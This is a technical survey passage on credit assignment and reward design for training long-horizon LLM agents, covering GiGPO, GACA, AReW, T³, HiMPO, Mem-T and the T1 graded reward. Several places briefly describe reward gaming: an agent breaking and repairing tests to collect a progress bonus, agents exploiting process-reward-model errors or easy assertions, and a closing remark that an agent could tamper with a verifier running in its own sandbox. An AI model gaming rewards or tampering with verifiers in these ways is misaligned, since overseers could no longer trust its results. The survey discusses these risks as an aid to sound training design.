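A trainer can also estimate credit for individual steps from rollouts it already has. GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) finds steps where several rollouts on the same task had the same observation. Suppose two agents stand in front of the same closed fridge. One opens it and soon finishes the task, while the other walks away and fails. GiGPO compares the discounted returns from that point on, so opening the fridge gets positive credit and walking away gets negative credit. It adds this step-level advantage to GRPO's episode-level advantage.

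Agents with the same observation can be in different situations, however. One may get a better result because it has already checked the cupboards. Zhang proves that in the worst case, it is impossible to tell from the data even whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be up or down, and the recorded action always matches it and always succeeds. The data never show what either action does when the switch is in the other position, so one action could be better or worse on average than the other. An agent can reliably match the switch only if it has information about the position, for example from an earlier observation. A comparison based only on the current observation then leaves out the information that explains the agent's choice.

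Hindsight credit starts from the outcome and works back. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a \mid h, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid h, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid h)}.$$

If an action is more common among successes than in the policy's usual behaviour, it raised the chance of success. In the 20-choice task, "left" at the seventh step appears in every success but in only half of all rollouts, a ratio of 2. For every other choice, the ratio is 1. In a long text history, the same situation rarely occurs twice, so a method has to estimate these probabilities or find turns that are similar enough to compare.

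*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes the second route. Its agent periodically summarises its work and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. The trainer matches similar turns across the group of rollouts. A turn gets extra positive credit if at least two successful rollouts cite it and no failed ones do. It can get a stronger penalty if only failed rollouts cite it, and it gets no boost if both successful and failed ones do. On BrowseComp-Plus, this method beat the strongest other training method by 8.5 points with an eight-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had only 83 questions, so those leads amount to about seven and five questions.

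Episode-level credit is coarse, while step-level credit depends on small and sometimes misleading comparisons. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, a method that combines the two, giving step-level credit more weight at steps where the agent's response was unusually improbable under its own policy. The table compares success rates for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The PPO and SCALE figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the GRPO and GiGPO figures are from earlier work, as reported in the GACA paper.

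| Method | Source of credit | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value function | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | Whole episode | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | Episode plus matching observations | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| SCALE | Value function plus predicted success | 93.4% | 97.4% | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| GACA | Adaptive mix of episode and step | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

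The table overstates what better credit achieved, because the training set-ups differ. With only episode-level credit, the smaller model scored 85.9% on ALFWorld in the GACA researchers' set-up, 13 points above the GRPO figure they quote. Comparisons within that set-up are more informative. Step-level credit alone gave 84.6%, an even mix of the two gave 93.1%, and the adaptive mix gave 96.9%. Shuffling the adaptive weights among the steps of each rollout cut the result to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got which weights. These figures still need some caution, because 96.9% comes from the best checkpoint of one training run. The final checkpoint scored 96.1%.

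It is still unclear how a model's uncertainty should affect credit. Wang and colleagues shrink the shared advantage at uncertain steps to reduce noise, and also report gains over GRPO on both tests. GACA gives step-level comparisons more weight when a response is improbable, on the theory that this is when the choice of action matters. The two rules could work together, but neither directly measures whether a step affected the outcome.

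### Are outcome rewards inherently worse?

The strongest objection to blaming the reward comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025). It proves that, given suitable data, learning from outcome rewards is not much harder statistically than learning from a reward at every step, in that the extra data needed grows polynomially with the horizon rather than exponentially.

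In their setting, a rollout's total reward is the sum of $H$ step rewards, and the learner sees only the totals for $n$ recorded rollouts. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate step-reward functions, which includes the true one, it picks the function whose sums best fit the totals. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected return of a new policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ the return predicted by the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

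$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The learner can then pass the fitted rewards to any algorithm designed for step rewards. If $C$ stays fixed, doubling the horizon means this bound requires eight times as many rollouts.

The result is surprising because the fitted function could overrate one step, underrate a later one by the same amount, and still get every total right. The proof relies on states that many rollouts pass through. What happens after such a state does not depend on how the agent reached it, so the data contain many combinations of beginnings and endings. If the combined error varied between beginnings, the endings could not cancel it every time, and some totals would be wrong. When the totals are accurate, the combined error up to each common state must therefore be nearly constant, which keeps the total error small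 for a new policy that visits the same states.

$C$ measures coverage. Each state and action has a ratio, which is how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action divided by how often this happens in the data, and $C$ is the largest of these ratios. For example, a task might have 20 left-right choices, each adding 1/20 to the reward if it is correct, with the current step number as the state. A perfect policy makes each correct choice every time and random data contain it half the time, so $C$ is 2. The total rewards are enough to learn every choice, even though the perfect sequence appears about once in a million random rollouts.

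On the combination lock, the state must also include whether every choice so far was correct. Only about one in a million random rollouts reaches the last correct choice, so $C$ is about a million. Step rewards recorded in the same data would cover that choice just as rarely. The theorem limits how much more data is needed when only outcomes are recorded, but it does not make exploration easier.

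Long tasks for language models may violate the coverage assumption for another reason. If the state is all the text so far, the last state contains the whole rollout. In the task where each correct choice adds 1/20, defining the state this way is enough to raise $C$ from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token is an action added to the text, covering states and actions essentially means covering whole rollouts, which can make $C$ exponentially larger. Treating histories with the same latest observation as one state doesn't solve the problem if part of the environment is hidden, because the future may still depend on earlier events. A short summary that kept everything relevant would restore coverage, but the agent would first have to learn to write one.

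When coverage is poor, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, but that doesn't prove outcome rewards are exponentially worse. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an exponential gap between outcome and per-step feedback for agents that collect their own data. It also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes alone when a related coverage condition holds.

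Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step rewards in practice is probably due to weak algorithms. The ALFWorld results partly support this, since an adaptive mix scored 11 points higher than episode-level credit with the same kind of outcome reward. But ALFWorld tasks last at most 50 steps in a small simulated house, where agents often return to the same situations. In a long software task, two rollouts may have almost no situations in common after the first few commands.

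## What does hidden state add to the difficulty?

The lock with 20 left-or-right choices takes about a million attempts because the agent cannot see whether its choices so far are right. If a lamp on the lock stayed green until the first mistake and then turned red, the agent would learn at least one more correct choice from each failed attempt and would open the lock within 21 attempts.

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) uses a lock to show how hard learning can be when the state is hidden. The lock is in a good state until the first wrong choice and in a bad state from then on, and the two states look identical until the last step. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, any algorithm needs at least $A^{\Omega(H)}$ rollouts for an even chance of finding a good policy, so the number of rollouts grows exponentially with the horizon.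 This result dates back to 2016 and holds for every method of exploration or credit assignment.

### When observations reveal enough

In most tasks, the observations give at least some information about the state. Liu and colleagues formalize this as a condition called "weakly revealing". Each step has a matrix of the probabilities of each observation in each state, with a row for every observation and a column for every state. The environment is weakly revealing if the smallest singular value of this matrix is at least some positive number $\alpha$ at every step. Any two mixtures of states with no state in common then produce different frequencies of observations.

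For a lamp that shows the right colour with probability $q$, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} q & 1-q \\ 1-q & q \end{pmatrix},$$

and its smallest singular value is $2q-1$ when $q$ is at least 1/2. So $\alpha$ is 1 for a perfect lamp, 0.2 for a lamp that is right 60% of the time, and 0 for one that changes colour at random. The condition is "weak" because a single observation only has to shift the odds between states.

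Under this condition, the number of rollouts needed to find a near-optimal policy is polynomial in the number of states, actions and observations, the horizon and $1/\alpha$. The algorithm that achieves this keeps every model of the environment that fits the past observations almost as well as the best one does. From these it picks the model with the highest predicted return and follows the best policy for it. If the prediction was wrong, the new observations are evidence against that model. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that more rollouts are needed when observations reveal less about the hidden state, which corresponds to a smaller $\alpha$. With a slightly different measure of $\alpha$, both the best guarantee the paper cites and its own lower bound grow as $1/\alpha^2$, so halving $\alpha$ means about four times as many rollouts.

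One yes-or-no answer cannot separate eight possible faults, so the eight-part machine fails the one-step condition. Three well-chosen answers can, and Liu and colleagues extend their guarantee to environments that reveal the state over $m$ consecutive steps. The number of rollouts then includes a factor of $A^m$, and they prove that a factor of $A^{m-1}$ is unavoidable in the worst case. A long task can therefore still be learnable if a few actions reveal the state at any point, but the number of rollouts can again be exponential if revealing it takes 20 actions.

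The guarantee has little bearing on language model training, because the algorithm can take exponential time to run and learns by fitting models that predict the observations. GRPO and REINFORCE learn from the reward alone, so the machine's answers help them only if the agent already uses those answers well enough to change the reward.

### Two skills that depend on each other

To repair the machine reliably, an agent has to choose informative tests and draw the right conclusions from the answers. If it ignores the answers and replaces a part at random, it succeeds one time in eight whichever tests it runs. Every test then has an advantage of zero, so training on the reward does not make informative tests more likely. If it always tests all eight parts at once, the answer is always yes, and no way of interpreting the answers can raise its success rate above one in eight.

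Partial skill gives a signal, but a faint one. Suppose the agent uses halving tests in a share $x$ of its rollouts and useless tests in the rest. Independently, it follows the answers in a share $y$ and replaces a random part in the rest. Its success rate is

$$P = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{7}{8}\,xy.$$

The benefit of using halving tests more often is proportional to $y$, and the benefit of following the answers more often is proportional to $x$. If $y$ is 0.05, switching from useless tests to halving tests raises the success rate from 12.5% to 16.9%. It takes about 130 rollouts with each kind of test for the standard error to shrink to the size of this difference. If $y$ is 0.5, the same switch raises the success rate to 56.3%, and two rollouts with each kind of test are enough.

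### Information self-locking

According to Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, language-model agents can get stuck in this way. They divide the agent's work into action selection, which determines what it observes, and belief tracking, which updates its estimate of the hidden state. The same model does both in alternating turns. They call it "information self-locking" when training leaves both skills weak because each needs the other to earn a reward.

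They measured the two skills separately in two testbeds. In the first, preference estimation, a simulated user has hidden preferences over the attributes of a set of items. The agent picks two items and a few attributes, asks which item the user prefers on those attributes, and revises its estimate of the preferences. A question counts as informative if neither item is better on every chosen attribute, since otherwise the answer is certain in advance. Belief tracking is measured as the change in how closely the estimate matches the true preferences.

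The second testbed, MediQ, gives the agent a short description of a patient and a multiple-choice medical question. The agent can question the patient, played by another language model, before answering. Here the measure of action selection is the number of new clinical facts the agent's question brings out, and the measure of belief tracking is the change in the gap between the agent's confidence in the correct answer and its confidence in the wrong answer it favors most.

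When Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO on the final reward, the reward rose in both testbeds, but belief tracking improved only a little and action selection stayed flat or got worse. To find out why, they kept the agent's questions and the replies fixed but replaced its belief updates with better ones from a hand-written rule or a stronger model. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with the reward, which showed that the agent's poor use of the replies had hidden the value of its questions.

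They also replaced every patient's answer in MediQ with "Unknown". The untrained model's accuracy fell from 41.25% to 30.5%, and the trained model's fell from 61% to 55.5%. Training added about 20 points with real answers and 25 points without them, so the improvement did not depend on what the patients said. The trained model also kept its initial judgement more often, with a consistency score of 92.8 compared with 78.7 before training.

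Self-locking is the more likely explanation for the smaller drop, because the agent was not asking better questions. The drop alone would not show this, since a better diagnostician may also need fewer answers. The size of the effect is less certain. The paper's main results list 50.5% for plain PPO on MediQ, so the 61% must come from a different run or test setting.

### What the theorem proves

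Zou and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast the two skills can grow. Let $I$ be the informativeness of the agent's actions, defined as the expected rise in the probability of the true state if an exact Bayesian reasoner had processed the observations. Let $C$ be the agent's belief-tracking ability, defined as the expected sum of all the upward moves in its own belief in the true state. When both are small, the increases from one update with step size $\eta$ satisfy

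$$\Delta I \le \eta\, a\, C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(b\, I + c\, C),$$

up to terms much smaller than $\eta$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants that depend on the problem. Action selection can improve only as fast as belief tracking allows. Belief tracking has a term of its own, because an agent can learn to make better use of the same evidence. This fits the training runs, in which belief tracking improved somewhat while action selection did not.

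The proof needs several assumptions:

- The expected reward depends only on the agent's final belief in the true state, and changes smoothly with it.
- Each action always produces the same observation in a given state.
- The damage from bad belief updates does not depend on which action the agent chose.
- The expected progress in one step is at most a constant times $C$.
- No belief the agent can reach opens up much more information than $I$ suggests.
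- A small difference in belief now leads to at most a proportionate difference later.
- The gradients are bounded, and $I$ and $C$ change smoothly with the weights.

The result depends largely on the assumption about progress in one step. If an action affects the reward only through the belief, and one step can improve the belief by at most a multiple of $C$, the advantage of a good action must also shrink as $C$ does. The theorem makes this mechanism precise, but it doesn't establish that real agents meet the assumption. It also analyses an update to each skill separately, whereas a real update changes both skills through the same weights.

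The lock slows the start of training but need not be permanent. The theorem gives a minimum number of updates before the agent can leave the low-skill region, and this minimum grows only logarithmically with how far below the edge the agent starts. The machine behaves similarly if training adjusts $x$ and $y$ directly. When the two are equal, each grows at a rate proportional to its size, so going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes as long as going from 0.1 to 1. Noise slows the early stage further, and a training run may end before the agent gets through it.

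### Shifting credit within a rollout

Zou and colleagues' remedy, AReW (advantage reweighting), adds a simple judgement of each step. An action gets +1 if it brought out new evidence, −1 if it did not, and 0 if the judgement is unclear. A belief update gets +1 if the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer rose and −1 if it fell. Judging belief updates requires the correct answer, which only the trainer has.

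If a rollout has $n_+$ steps judged good and $n_-$ judged bad, AReW changes the advantage of step $t$ to

$$\hat A_t = A_t + \lambda u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is $1/n_+$ for a good step, $-1/n_-$ for a bad one and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With two good steps and three bad ones, the adjustments are +1/2 each and −1/3 each, which add up to zero. The reward itself does not change. The adjustment applies even if every rollout in a GRPO group fails, as long as a rollout contains both good and bad steps.

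The table shows test scores for two small open models trained with PPO. The preference tasks vary in how many attributes a question covers. The last two rows show results for troubleshooting dialogues, in which the agent must find out what is wrong with a customer's device. Scores are success percentages, except in the two "all attributes" tasks, which use a graded score.

| Task | Qwen 7B, PPO | AReW, actions only | AReW, actions and beliefs | Llama 8B, PPO | AReW, actions only | AReW, actions and beliefs |
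|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 2 attributes per question | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, 3 attributes per question | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| Preferences, all 8 attributes | 30.5 | 39.6 | 47.9 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 61.3 |
| Preferences, all 6 attributes | 32.0 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 6.0 | 56.9 | 54.7 |
| MediQ | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
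| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 | 31.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |

AReW improved scores in every case, by 0.4 to 66.7 points. The largest gains came on preference tasks where plain PPO had learned very little, as one would expect if AReW frees stuck agents. Gains on MediQ and troubleshooting were smaller, from about 4 to 21 points. Zou and colleagues also saw self-locking with GRPO, so sampling a group of rollouts does not prevent it.

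In theory, AReW makes actions more informative whenever more than half of the judgements, weighted by importance, are right. Zou and colleagues tested this by flipping judgements at random on the preference task with three attributes. The score fell from 80.3 with no flips to 40.0 with 10% flipped, rose to 65.0 with 20%, and was 30.3 with 50%. The rise between 10% and 20% suggests that results vary a lot between runs. Judgements contain no information when half are flipped, yet the score was still 12 points above plain PPO. Either that gap is due to chance or part of AReW's benefit does not depend on the judgements being right.

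It is also unclear how much the agents' questions improved. On MediQ, the paper's own measure of new evidence rose from 0.222 with plain PPO to 0.539 with AReW, but AReW trains on nearly the same measure. GPT-5's ratings of the questions against a rubric rose only from 0.275 to 0.335. On the preference task with three attributes, GPT-5's ratings rose from 0.177 to 0.669, so the improvement there is much clearer.

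Self-locking can take a different form when someone else can do the work. In a simulated telecom help desk from the benchmark τ²-bench, both the agent and the customer can carry out repairs. As training with plain PPO went on, the agent told the customer what to do more often and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks but not those that needed the agent's tools. After 70 training steps, the average reward was 0.20 with plain PPO and 0.50 with AReW. In a version without a customer, AReW based its positive judgements on the benchmark's list of expected actions, which gives much more help than knowing whether a question brought out new information.

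### When the agent loses track

An agent that starts with good questions can still lose track of the truth partway through a task. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, studied rollouts in which the agent's belief drifts away from the truth. They assume that the further the belief has drifted, the larger the error in the next update. Under this assumption, an agent whose belief drifts far enough enters what they call the belief-trap region, where it makes no further progress on average and takes repetitive or useless actions for the rest of the rollout.

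The useless ending can also make the credit for a good early action negative. Suppose an early question raises the value function's prediction of success from 0.3 to 0.5. The agent then loses track, the prediction slides to 0.1 over ten turns, and the attempt fails. With generalized advantage estimation at $\lambda = 1$, the question's credit is the final return of 0 minus the earlier prediction of 0.3, or −0.3, so training would make the agent less likely to ask a useful question. If the calculation stopped where the slide began, the credit would be +0.2. The 2025 paper proves that the credit turns negative when the useless ending is long enough compared with the stretch between the action and the trap.

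Its remedy, T³, ends a training rollout once the agent stops narrowing down the possibilities. In a number-guessing game, the rollout ends when a guess contradicts earlier feedback. In a task about identifying hidden logic circuits, it ends after three turns that rule out no candidates. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, T³ raised PPO's score on the circuits from 61.7% to 77.8% and GRPO's score on number guessing from 61.3% to 91.4%. The largest gain was in recommending films to a simulated user, where the score of GSPO, a variant of GRPO, rose from 14.7% to 55.7%. But GRPO improved by only 2 points on the circuits, and GSPO's results on a set of puzzles hardly changed.

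Part of the benefit comes from shorter rollouts. Ending circuit rollouts at random, with a 10% chance at each step, raised PPO's score to 69%, an increase almost half as large as the one from T³. A 50% chance cut the score to 13.2%, because most rollouts ended before the agent had learned anything. T³ also gave little benefit to a three-billion-parameter model. Zou and colleagues suggest that a weak model falls into the trap so early that little useful behaviour remains to reinforce.

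### Notes that pay off hundreds of turns later

An agent has to store its belief about the hidden state somewhere. In a short task, the whole history fits in the prompt, but in a long one, many agents write notes, drop the older text and rely on the notes from then on. *Mem-T* (Yue, Peng et al., 2026) describes tasks in which an agent performs hundreds of memory operations over about 500 turns before it receives a single right-or-wrong reward. An answer can depend on a note the agent wrote much earlier, while most notes are irrelevant to any particular question.

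Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, treat such a summary as a belief in the form of text. They prove that the return lost by relying on a summary $z$ instead of the full history $h$ is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\max_k I(Y_k; h_k \mid z_k)}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $Y$ is whatever matters for the task, such as the answers to later questions. The term under the root is the information about $Y$ that the history contains and the summary lacks. If the summary keeps everything relevant, nothing is lost. But the bound is very loose numerically. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is useful only if the missing information is below about 0.0003 bits.

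Jeong and colleagues use the bound to justify rewarding each update to the summary according to how well a separate model can predict $Y$ from the summary. A summariser trained on this reward alone could learn to invent plausible text that fits the target, so a second reward ties each update to what the agent has just read.

Notes also break GRPO's assumption that all the rollouts in a group face the same situation. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory-R2* that this happens as soon as two rollouts store different notes. One may do worse in its twentieth session only because of a bad note it stored in its third. Their method saves the agent's notes at chosen points, runs the next session several times from the same notes, and compares only those runs. It scores each run on questions whose evidence appeared in that session. They also keep an ordinary whole-rollout reward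 and lengthen training from 8 sessions to 16 and then 32.

HiMPO, a method from Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HiMPO*, needs no extra runs. After each rewrite of the notes, it calculates how likely the model is to produce the correct answer with the new notes and with the old ones, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The difference in average log-probability per token is

$$\Delta_t = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{new notes}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{old notes}).$$

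HiMPO compares this figure across the group of rollouts. It then gives the figure more weight if knowing the correct answer makes a helpful note more likely, or a harmful note less likely, than the corresponding notes in other rollouts.

On the eight-part machine, suppose the fault is in part 6 and the old notes narrow it to parts 5 to 8. A test of parts 1, 2, 5 and 6 has just returned yes. Together, these leave parts 5 and 6, so a perfect reasoner gives part 6 a probability of 1/2. If the agent rewrites its notes and leaves out the earlier result, four parts remain possible, the probability falls to 1/4, and the rewrite scores −0.69. If it correctly writes "part 5 or 6", the probability stays at 1/2 and the rewrite scores zero, because the latest result is still in the prompt. The comparison is therefore better at penalizing lost facts than at rewarding saved ones. HiMPO partly makes up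 for this by passing credit from later notes back to earlier ones.

On Local Wiki Search, where the agent answers several questions in one task, HiMPO averaged an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 40.2. MemPO, an earlier method that also rewards notes, scored 37.6, and GRPO without notes scored 30.5. HiMPO led MemPO by nearly 5 points with two or four questions per task, but by only about 1 point with six, eight or ten. This is disappointing, because better credit for notes ought to matter most in the longest tasks. The MemPO figures come from its original paper, and a reproduction in the HiMPO paper differed from them by up to half a point.

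There is more direct evidence that HiMPO identifies useful notes, though the effect is weak. HiMPO tested this in 250 rollouts by restoring the old version of a note and letting the agent continue. Reverting the note with the most credit lowered F1 by 0.030, compared with 0.011 for a random note and 0.003 for the one with the least credit. Across all notes, the correlation between credit and effect was only 0.16.

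Mem-T assigns credit to the agent's earlier notes once a question arrives. It samples several attempts to find the answer in the stored notes and computes an advantage for each attempt. A note receives a share of this advantage if the agent wrote it from the part of the conversation that contains the evidence, and a tenth as much if the agent retrieved it during the attempt. Mem-T then trains the model to reproduce the top-scoring half of the memory operations.

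On LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, Mem-T with a four-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 49.4 before training, 53.6 with ordinary GRPO and 58.7 with its own training method. That method also gives finer credit for searching the notes, which contributed more than the credit for writing them. The score fell to 55.4 when note-writing was left untrained and to 53.4 when searching was.

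These scores cannot be used to rank HiMPO and Mem-T, because the two methods use different tests and models. For training, HiMPO needs the text of the correct answer, while Mem-T works best with labels that show where in the conversation the evidence appeared. Without those labels, Mem-T can credit only the notes that the agent retrieved, so a vital note that the agent never looked up would earn no credit.

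## How far do finer or more frequent scores help?

An evaluator can provide more information by giving a finer score at the end of a rollout or by giving scores more often during it. Suppose an agent writes a program that must pass ten tests. A pass/fail reward is 1 only if all ten pass. A finer score, still given once at the end, is the number of tests that pass. To give scores more often, the trainer runs the tests after every turn and rewards the agent whenever another one passes. Both approaches need an evaluator that reports more than success or failure, unlike methods that spread a single outcome over the steps of a rollout.

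A finer score mostly helps by making the reward more informative and more varied. If each of the ten tests passes independently with probability 0.6, all ten pass in only 0.6% of attempts. A pass/fail reward then carries 0.05 bits per attempt, while a count of the tests passed carries 2.7. In a GRPO group of eight attempts, the pass/fail rewards are all identical 95% of the time, while the counts are all identical in about one in 44,000 groups. But the count doesn't show which action made the seventh test pass. More frequent scores can show this, but they may change what the agent learns to aim for.

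### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A careless bonus for progress can pay an agent for going round in circles. If every newly passing test earns 0.1, the agent can break a test and repair it for another 0.1. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, removes this incentive by charging the agent for lost progress. The trainer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that represents how promising each state is, and changes the reward for each step to

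$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over a rollout of $T$ actions, the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the added terms cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1).$$

If the trainer gives every final state a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ is left. The agent's actions cannot affect the state it starts from, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

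On the eight-part machine, let the potential be the chance of success with perfect play from the current position. It starts at 1. Testing parts 1 to 4 first keeps it at 1, so that test earns 0. If the answer is no and the agent then tests parts 1 and 2, the potential drops to 1/2 and the wasted test immediately earns −1/2. With one test left, the agent can narrow the fault to two parts. Replacing one of them earns +1/2 if the machine works and −1/2 if it doesn't. The rewards total 0 for a success and −1 for a failure, which is the original reward minus 1.

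The benefit of shaping is faster learning. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) presents Eric Wiewiora's proof that shaping is equivalent to keeping the original reward and starting the learner's estimates of $Q$ at the potential $\Phi$ instead of zero. With a good potential, a value function therefore doesn't have to pass a final reward back one step at a time. But shaping doesn't help a method that ignores the timing of rewards. In GRPO, all attempts in a group start from the same state, so without discounting, shaping adds the same constant to every return, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

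The guarantee also depends on the final potential being zero. Suppose the potential is the share of tests that pass, there is no discount, and the trainer does not set the final potential to zero. The added rewards then sum to the share of tests passed at the end minus the share at the start. This is a finer final score spread over the task, and it changes the goal because an agent that fails the task is now rewarded for partial success.

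### Models and rules that score each step

A process reward model is trained to score intermediate steps. In the best-known early example, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers had people label individual lines of a model's mathematics solutions. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from a large set of candidates for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. The researchers used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

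Later work extended the idea to agents. Web-Shepherd checks a browsing agent's progress against a list of subgoals, and AgentPRM scores each step on the estimated chance of success and how much the step advanced the task. Wang and colleagues point out that such models are slow to run and that an agent can learn to exploit their errors. Scoring an agent's step is also harder than checking a line of a proof, because whether a click was useful may depend on a part of the website that neither the agent nor the scoring model has seen yet.

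In a simulator, simple rules can replace the learned scorer. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on household tasks and robot-arm control with three rewards at every turn. The first is for completing the task, and the second is for reaching a subgoal for the first time. The third depends on behaviour. In the household tasks, for example, it penalises impossible actions such as picking up an object while already holding one. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 56.0% to 65.2% on the household tasks and from 40.0% to 48.3% on the robot arm. These gains can't be attributed to the rewards alone, because the same training stage also assigned credit by turn instead of by token.

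### A finer score for very long tasks

*T1* (September 2026) describes a large trial of a finer final score. T1 is a 122-billion-parameter model from Tencent that carries out tasks through a command line, such as finding the change that introduced a bug, repairing it and proving that the repair works. A rollout can last more than 300 turns. With a pass/fail reward, many of the training tasks were so hard that complete successes were too rare to teach the model much. But each task's verifier reports every check, or assertion, separately, so the developers used the reward

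$$r = \frac{P}{20},$$

where $P$ is the number of assertions that pass at the end.

The developers scored the number of assertions passed rather than the share because the tasks vary in size. Passing 10 of 20 assertions on a hard task gives the same share as passing 2 of 4 on an easy one, although the first may take far more work. Dividing the number passed by 20 on every task gives scores of 0.5 and 0.1. This makes sense only if each assertion represents a similar amount of work. The developers aimed for that when they generated the tasks, but they describe it as approximate. The median task has 4 assertions, the largest has about 35, and 20 is near the 90th percentile. They kept the divisor fixed because dividing by the largest count in each batch would have changed the value function's target from batch to batch.

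The formula has some odd effects. Solving the median task earns only 0.2, while solving the largest can earn 1.75. Each passed assertion adds 0.05, with no bonus for finishing the task, although the main benchmark counts only complete solutions. If the assertion report is missing or unreadable, the reward reverts to pass/fail, so solving the task earns 1, five times as much as solving the median task with a readable report.

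This is an outcome reward with more possible values, although its developers call it a "dense process reward". The agent receives one number at its last token, with no shaping and no reward for individual turns, so all credit assignment is left to the value function. A task with 4 assertions has 5 possible scores, which carry at most 2.3 bits of information, and a task with 35 assertions has 36, which carry at most 5.2 bits.

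The table shows three training runs, with results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Reward | Starting model | Training tasks | Value function | Before | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Base model | 14,601 tasks from a public collection | No warm-up | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Graded | After supervised training | 37,484 synthetic tasks | Warmed up | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Graded | After supervised training | 15,000 audited synthetic tasks | Warmed up | 49.4% | 64.0% |

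The pass/fail run gained 3.4 points and the best graded run gained 14.6, but the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the runs also differed in their starting model, training tasks, value-function warm-up, and use of a technique that keeps the model's internal routing the same during generation and training. The value function alone could account for much of the gap. In the pass/fail run, its explained variance started at −33.6 and stayed negative for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. A negative value means that using the value function as a baseline adds noise instead of removing it. *T1* acknowledges that no pass/fail run matched the graded run in everything but the reward.

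The 64.0% is also the best score among the checkpoints, which were tested every ten steps. From step 20 to step 60, scores stayed between 55.1% and 57.3%. Most of the improvement came on medium-difficulty tasks, where success rose from 58% to 78%. On hard tasks it rose only from 30% to 33%, which is disappointing for a reward meant to help a model learn from tasks it cannot yet complete.

Better value prediction did not raise the reward by itself, as the developers had already found in runs with a 27-billion-parameter model. Their explanation is that a value function learns to predict whatever the reward measures. If nearly every attempt at a hard task scores zero, an accurate prediction is also near zero and does not reflect partial progress. This result led them to look at the tasks and the reward instead.

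A finer score was not enough by itself either. With GRPO and the same graded reward, the model scored 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20, while the main run, which used PPO, had reached 56.2% by step 10. The difference is only four tasks out of 89, and the GRPO test was short. In GRPO, it makes no difference whether the reward is the number of assertions passed or the share passed, because every attempt in a group has the same number of assertions and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale.

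### Keeping the count honest

Rewarding an agent for passing assertions gives it an incentive to collect easy ones. T1 guards against this mainly through its choice of tasks. Another language model audited the tasks and rejected any with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution or verifiers too weak to check the goal. In one pass, it accepted 5,902 tasks, marked 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847. The developers then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again. They also shuffled the tasks, which were stored in order of quality, so that the rewards would not drift during training. However, the verifier runs in a sandbox that the agent controls, and nothing checks at run time whether the agent has tampered with the verifier.

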